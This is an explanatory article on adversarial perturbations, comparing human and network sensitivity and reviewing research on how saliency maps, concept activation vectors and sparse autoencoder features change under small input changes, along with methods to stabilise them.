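The answer depends on which network people are compared with. Engstrom and colleagues found that an L2 budget of 3 reduced a standard network's accuracy from 98% to 5% on the nine broad categories that Gaziv and colleagues used. Changing about 90% of people's answers took a budget of 30, ten times as large. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the attack on the network used that network's own weights, while the attack on people relied on perturbations transferred from networks. A better attack on people might need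 a smaller budget.

Gaziv and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing the perturbations on a second robust network that had not been used to design them. The perturbations had to be about twice as large to reduce people's accuracy as much as this network's. The gap between people and robust networks is therefore much smaller than the gap between people and standard ones.

People and ordinary networks still differ greatly when the perturbations are very small. In the omelette experiment at 2/255, people chose the predicted picture 52% of the time, while a network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. Measured from the 50% expected by chance, the network's bias was about 18 times as large.

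Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from people's richer visual experience, the many tasks they use vision for, their understanding of three-dimensional objects, and the feedback connections in their brains. Elsayed and colleagues also suspected feedback, because their perturbations generally lost their effect when people had more time. But extra time does not protect people from every perturbation, since those made with robust models worked about equally well at all the viewing times tested.

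Another possibility is that people recognise objects from a narrow range of detail, neither very coarse nor very fine, whereas networks use a much broader range. *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream* proposes that people lose some information by using this narrow range but gain robustness. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, however, training networks to rely on the human range made them less robust, which suggests that copying this range is not a simple way to make networks robust.

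### Can a system with concepts be sensitive?

People have concepts of cats and dogs, yet invisible or barely visible perturbations can slightly bias their judgements, so having concepts must be compatible with some sensitivity to perturbations. If the argument's first premise requires a system with concepts to respond identically whenever the same concepts apply, people do not meet that requirement either. A defender of the argument has to specify how much sensitivity would show that a system lacks concepts.

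The kind of response may matter as well as its size. Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one, and the participants who picked the more cat-like omelette did not think it was a cat. An ordinary classifier has to pick a label, so its output cannot reflect this distinction, and some of its strange answers may mean only that no other label fitted better.

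This excuses fewer mistakes than it might seem to, because a classifier can represent uncertainty by dividing its probability among several labels. For the nonsense patterns that Dujmović and colleagues used, the network gave a single label a probability above 99%, although people thought several labels fitted about equally well.

Freiesleben's coactivation condition can be met to different degrees, so a standard network could represent "dog" to some extent and still be much less reliable than a person. For robust networks, the remaining difference in sensitivity is too small to show that people have concepts and these networks do not. Their disagreements with people over the pictures of lions and race cars are better evidence of a difference in concepts, and those pictures did not involve small perturbations.

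## Do methods for reading concepts out of a network give stable answers?

Researchers cannot see a network's features directly, so they study them with tools such as saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders. A small perturbation might change a tool's output even when the network's answer stays the same. These tools give a separate output for each input, whereas feature visualisation produces pictures for a unit, so researchers can compare the tools' outputs before and after a perturbation.

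### Saliency maps that change while the answer stays the same

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, call an explanation fragile if a perturbation too small for people to notice can change it substantially without changing the network's label. They tested three ways of scoring the importance of each pixel:

- The simple gradient method uses the size of the gradient of the predicted class's score.
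- Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a series of pictures between a reference picture and the photograph.
- DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference picture and traces the differences back to the pixels.

The tests used 512 photographs that SqueezeNet, a small ImageNet classifier, had labelled correctly, and limited perturbations to an L∞ norm of 8/255. The perturbations were designed to lower the importance of the top pixels or to move the map's centre of mass. The network's labels did not change and its confidence hardly changed, but the maps often highlighted parts of the picture that people would consider irrelevant. In one example, a perturbation shifted the focus of all three maps from a truck to the cloud above it.

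Random changes to the input replaced more than 70% of the 1,000 most important pixels on average, but they barely altered the overall shape of the maps, so that figure exaggerates the visible difference. Deliberately chosen perturbations of the same size had a much larger effect.

Explanations based on training examples were fragile too. *Influence functions* estimate which training images most affected the network's error on a given picture. In a test on 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, on average only two of the five most influential images stayed in the top five after a chosen perturbation. For one sunflower, the top images changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses, although the network became more confident that the picture showed a sunflower.

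#### Why a map can change when the score does not

Small changes to an input can alter a network's answer without altering its saliency map. The gradient of a weighted sum is its list of weights, which is the same for every input. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier for 3s and 7s was very easy to fool, but no change to the input could have altered its gradient map.

The gradient can change from one input to another only if the score is a nonlinear function of the input. For example, a network's score could be the larger of two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, which it can compute as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

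| Picture | First pixel | Second pixel | Score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | (1, 0) |
| Perturbed | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | (0, 1) |

A change of 0.01 per pixel moves all the importance from one pixel to the other and leaves the score exactly the same.

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) describes the general case. All the pictures with the same score form a surface, and the gradient is at right angles to it. If the surface is flat, the gradient points the same way everywhere, but if it curves sharply, a short step along it can change the gradient's direction a lot. In the two-pixel example, the surface is a line with a corner, and the two pictures lie on either side of the corner.

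For a smooth network, they proved that the change in the gradient's direction has a limit. If n(p) is the gradient at picture p, rescaled to length 1, then

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q).

Here λ is the maximum curvature in the neighbourhood and d(p, q) is the length of the shortest path along the surface from p to q. ReLU networks have corners, where the curvature is unbounded.

Their experiments went further than those of Ghorbani and colleagues by giving a photograph a saliency map of the experimenter's choice. They looked for a perturbation δ that minimises

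‖h(x + δ) − h*‖² + γ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖²,

where h produces the map, h* is the chosen map and g gives the network's outputs. The constant γ sets the balance between the two aims. On VGG-16, they tested 100 pictures for each of six explanation methods, using the map of another photograph as the target. The perturbed pictures produced maps that closely resembled the targets, while every label stayed the same and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001. They even produced a map that spelled out the words "this explanation was manipulated".

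Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that saliency methods are broken. A gradient map correctly measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel of one particular picture, both before and after the perturbation. In the two-pixel example, the score depends on the first pixel in the original picture and on the second in the perturbed one. The error comes from treating such a map as a list of the things in the picture that led to the answer.

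### Concept activation vectors

A saliency map shows where the score is sensitive, but it doesn't name a concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced *testing with concept activation vectors* (TCAV), which measures how strongly a concept chosen by the researcher affects a class. To test whether "striped" matters for "zebra", a researcher takes these steps:

1. Train a probe to separate one layer's activations for striped things from its activations for random comparison pictures. The direction that the probe finds for "striped" is the *concept activation vector*, v.
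2. For each picture of a zebra, calculate how quickly the zebra score would rise if the layer's activations moved in the direction v.
3. Average the results over all the zebra pictures.
4. Repeat the procedure with random pictures in place of the striped ones, and use a statistical test to check that the two results differ.

The average and the test follow a version of the method in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), which examines attacks on concept-based tools. The quantity in step 2 is

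S = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

where f(x) is the list of activations and h computes the zebra score from them. If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and v is (0.8, 0.6, 0), then S = 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28. The positive value means that a small move towards "striped" would raise the zebra score.

The steps after the first provide some evidence about Freiesleben's functional-role condition, because they test whether the network's answer depends on the direction the probe found. But they test this only for tiny movements along that direction, and the gradient can change from one input to the next, as it does in a saliency map.

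The direction also depends on the comparison examples. Soni and colleagues repeated the calculation with 50 random seeds, which changed these examples, and used each direction to retrieve test pictures from the classes that have the concept. Their network was a VGG-16 retrained on 20 ImageNet classes. The table gives the average share of relevant pictures retrieved, with the range across seeds in brackets.

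| Concept | Pictures to retrieve | Standard method | Modified method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail | Two kinds of cat | 52% (18–86%) | 81% (62–90%) |
| Fur | Two kinds of cat | 43% (20–62%) | 56% (50–66%) |
| Fins | Two kinds of shark | 18% (1–41%) | 77% (66–83%) |

Depending on the seed, a researcher might have concluded that the layer represented tails well or hardly at all. The network was the same each time, so the instability came entirely from the method.

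The modified method averages the directions from several classifiers. It also adjusts every example slightly to raise the network's score for the class it predicts, which pushes the two groups of activations further apart. For "tail", these changes reduced the standard deviation across seeds from about 21 percentage points to 6. But the test counts cats rather than tails, so a stable direction labelled "tail" may actually represent "cat" and still do well.

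### Sparse autoencoder features in language models

Researchers often study language models with sparse autoencoders, which need no comparison examples. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing a single *token* (a word or part of a word) changes which features are active.

Their definition of robustness has two parts. Texts with similar meanings should activate similar features, and texts with unrelated meanings should activate different ones. Differences in meaning are hard to measure, so they count how many tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. For a text x, they then look for

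max over x′ of d(z, z′), where x′ differs from x by at most ε tokens.

Here z and z′ are the feature activations for the two texts, and ε is 1 in the experiments. A larger maximum means a less robust autoencoder. For whole sets of features, the distance d is 1 minus the *overlap*:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / k.

A and B are the sets of the k most active features for each text. If the two sets share 25 of their 100 features, the overlap is 25%.

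In short texts, the number of tokens changed is a weak guide to how much the meaning changed. Some texts in the experiments were headlines of five to ten tokens. Replacing "profits" with "goals" in such a headline could turn business news into sports news, in which case the features should change too.

The evaluation has four settings, which combine two aims with two levels of detail.

| Aim | All the top features | One feature |
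|---|---|---|
| Move away from the original text | Lower the overlap with the original's features | Switch the feature on or off |
| Move towards an unrelated text | Raise the overlap with that text's features | Switch the feature to its state for that text |

Li and colleagues tested Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion, using four collections of short texts. For each combination of model, autoencoder and collection, they selected 200 pairs of unrelated texts whose features overlapped little. The main results are for the larger Gemma model with an autoencoder of about 131,000 features. Changing one token could reduce the overlap with the original text's features to 20–30%, or nearly double the overlap with the unrelated text's features. The researchers could change more than 60% of the selected single features and switch off about 90% of the active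 ones. They could not switch on features with the lowest activations, probably because some features never respond to any text.

These results come from tokens chosen to have a large effect. To study ordinary rewording, the researchers had another language model produce 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. The average overlap with the original features was between 66% and 73%, depending on the model and autoencoder. The researchers also tracked the strongest features individually, and the synonyms never switched them off. Someone who looks only at the few strongest features would get a more stable reading than the overlap suggests.

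Part of the lost overlap may come from the cut-off. If the features ranked 20th and 21st have activations of 1.00 and 0.99, a change of 0.02 can swap them. A top-20 list then loses a feature, although the activations have hardly changed.

### Synonyms, paraphrases and proofs

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested five small language models with sparse autoencoders and *transcoders*. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses a few active features at a time, but it imitates the output of one part of the model instead of reconstructing its own input. They replaced one word with a synonym, replaced every content word before a target word, or had a language model rephrase the sentence. They compared the top 20 features at the target word before and after each change using the *Jaccard index*, J, which is the intersection over union from network dissection,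 applied here to two lists of features.

If 15 of the 20 features stay the same, the two lists together contain 25 different features, and J = 15/25 = 0.6. The table gives averages across layers.

| Model and tool | One synonym | All synonyms | Rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
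| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B, autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

These figures describe a worst case rather than a typical paraphrase. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff formed a box containing the model's activations for all the reworded versions, then searched the box for the point with the smallest overlap. That point may not correspond to any real sentence. They also chose target words with many meanings, which makes the test harder.

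Their main example replaces "someone" with "somebody" in a sentence about culturing a laboratory sample. In the original sentence, four of the eight strongest features for "culture" concerned biology. All four dropped out of the top eight at a point the search found inside the box, so the example does not show that writing "somebody" is enough to remove them.

In the table, stability seems to depend on the tool. GPT-2's transcoder was much more stable than its autoencoder, while for Gemma 2 2B the autoencoder was more stable. Each comparison is within one model, so the difference must come from the tools or from where in the model they take their input.

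#### What the proofs guarantee

A search can miss the worst case, so Ladner and Althoff also used a program that calculates limits for every point in the box at once. It may overestimate the range of possible outputs but never underestimates it. For an autoencoder, it proves a statement of the form

|hᵢ − SAE(h)ᵢ| ≤ δ, for every activation i and every point h in the box.

The proof guarantees that no activation in SAE(h), the autoencoder's reconstruction of h, is off by more than δ. In layer 1 of GPT-2, the proof holds for a δ below 1, about the size of the changes that rewording causes in the model's own activations. The proven error bounds were larger in later layers. Searches also found larger errors there, so the increase can't be due only to loose bounds.

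A small δ does not guarantee that the same features stay active, so Ladner and Althoff use a separate test to find features that are certain to remain in the top 20. A feature passes if fewer than 20 other features could reach its lowest possible value. If s features pass, J is at least s/(40 − s). In GPT-2's layer 6, even specially retrained autoencoders had only two or three such features, so J is guaranteed to be at least about 0.05 to 0.08. The true J could be much higher, because a feature that fails the test may still remain in the top 20.

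Neither calculation checks whether a feature's description is correct, or whether the autoencoder has a feature for every concept the model uses. Each proof also covers only one layer and one box. A paraphrase that wasn't used to build the box may fall outside it, and the boxes are still too small to combine the proofs for each layer into a proof for the whole model.

### An unstable method or an unstable model?

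A reading that changes when the input changes slightly may still be correct, because the model may be computing something different. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's most likely next token in 21% of cases. In those cases, an autoencoder that showed the same features for both inputs could fail to reflect a real change in the model.

In *Concept-SAE*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) used such changes to study which layers benefit most from retraining. They trained part of an autoencoder to score named concepts, such as "beard", in the layers of image classifiers. They then attacked the classifiers with the fast gradient sign method and measured how much the concept scores shifted in each layer. Retraining one layer at a time on a mixture of original and perturbed pictures generally helped most in layers with large shifts. In a ResNet-18 trained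 on faces, for example, retraining the layer with the largest shift raised accuracy on perturbed pictures by 28 percentage points, compared with 16 for the layer with the smallest shift.

This suggests that the scores reflected real weaknesses in the network. The evidence is not conclusive, because both the shift and the benefit tended to increase with depth in this network, and later layers might be better to retrain for some other reason.

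Li and colleagues argue that the instability in their experiments comes mainly from the autoencoder. They trained probes on the language models' own activations to detect broad properties, such as whether a headline was about business. After the one-token changes, the share of cases the probes missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and often by less than 1. The activations therefore still encoded the general topic even though many autoencoder features had changed.

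That check is too coarse to settle the question. An autoencoder always gives the same features for the same activations, so its features change only when the model's activations change. A probe for "business" can miss a change that affects only finer details, such as which company the headline mentions, and some of the altered features may describe those details.

Several kinds of experiment could separate the two explanations. The simplest keeps the network and the input fixed and varies only arbitrary choices in the method, as Soni and colleagues did with random seeds. Any change in the reading then comes from the method. Ladner and Althoff cite a study by Paulo and Belrose in which autoencoders also varied in this way, learning different features when trained on the same model and data.

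Researchers can test whether a perturbation changes how the model uses a feature, as well as whether the tool still detects it. They would remove the feature's direction from the model's activations on both the original and the perturbed input, and measure the effect on the answer in each case.

| Reading after the perturbation | Effect of removing the direction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
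| Feature disappears | Disappears too | The model has changed, and the reading is faithful |
| Feature disappears | Stays the same | The tool misses a feature that the model still uses |
| Feature remains | Disappears | The tool shows a feature that the model no longer uses |

Superposition would complicate this test because removing one direction also disturbs the features that overlap with it. In toy models, researchers can avoid this problem by checking a tool's output against the known features.

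Researchers also need to know how closely a tool matches the model before any perturbation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe one such comparison in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. When reconstructions from transcoders that work across several layers fully replaced the corresponding activations in an 18-layer language model, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of ordinary prompts. They add that researchers have not adequately tested the match on adversarial inputs.

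### Steadier methods

One way to steady a saliency map is to smooth out the corners in the network when calculating it. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced each ReLU with a smooth curve called softplus:

softplus(x) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx)).

A smaller β gives a gentler curve, and the bound on how far the gradient can turn shrinks in proportion to β. With β = 1, the gradient in the two-pixel example changes only from about (0.502, 0.498) to (0.498, 0.502). On real networks, smoothing recovered the original maps from manipulated pictures. Attacks designed for the smoothed maps were also less successful than attacks on the ordinary ones. *SmoothGrad*, which averages the gradient over 10 to 50 noisy copies of a picture, gave similar protection but took more computation.

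The smoothed map describes a smoothed version of the network, not the network that gave the answer. In the two-pixel example, it shows both pixels mattering about equally. This summarises the nearby inputs fairly, but it is wrong for each of the two pictures, where only one pixel affects the score.

More stable explanations can also be less detailed. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) studies saliency maps that must remain valid for every picture in a neighbourhood. As the perturbations grow, a map must become sparser to keep supporting the same label, because fewer features remain under all the changes.

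Ladner and Althoff trained autoencoders with a penalty on the range of possible reconstruction errors across the whole box. In layer 6 of GPT-2, this reduced the proven limit on the error by about 90% and the average number of active features from 74 to 14, but accuracy on unchanged sentences fell somewhat. The top 20 features were still not much more stable than before, which Ladner and Althoff attribute to the fragility of GPT-2 itself.

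Another possible reason is that the training rewarded accurate reconstruction, not keeping the same features active. And if only 14 features are active on average, a list of the top 20 usually includes some inactive ones, which makes the overlap hard to interpret.

Researchers who already know which concept they want to find may do better with an ordinary probe than with a sparse autoencoder. Barez and colleagues report that probes have outperformed sparse autoencoders at detecting known concepts. The changes that replaced most of the top autoencoder features barely affected Li and colleagues' probes.
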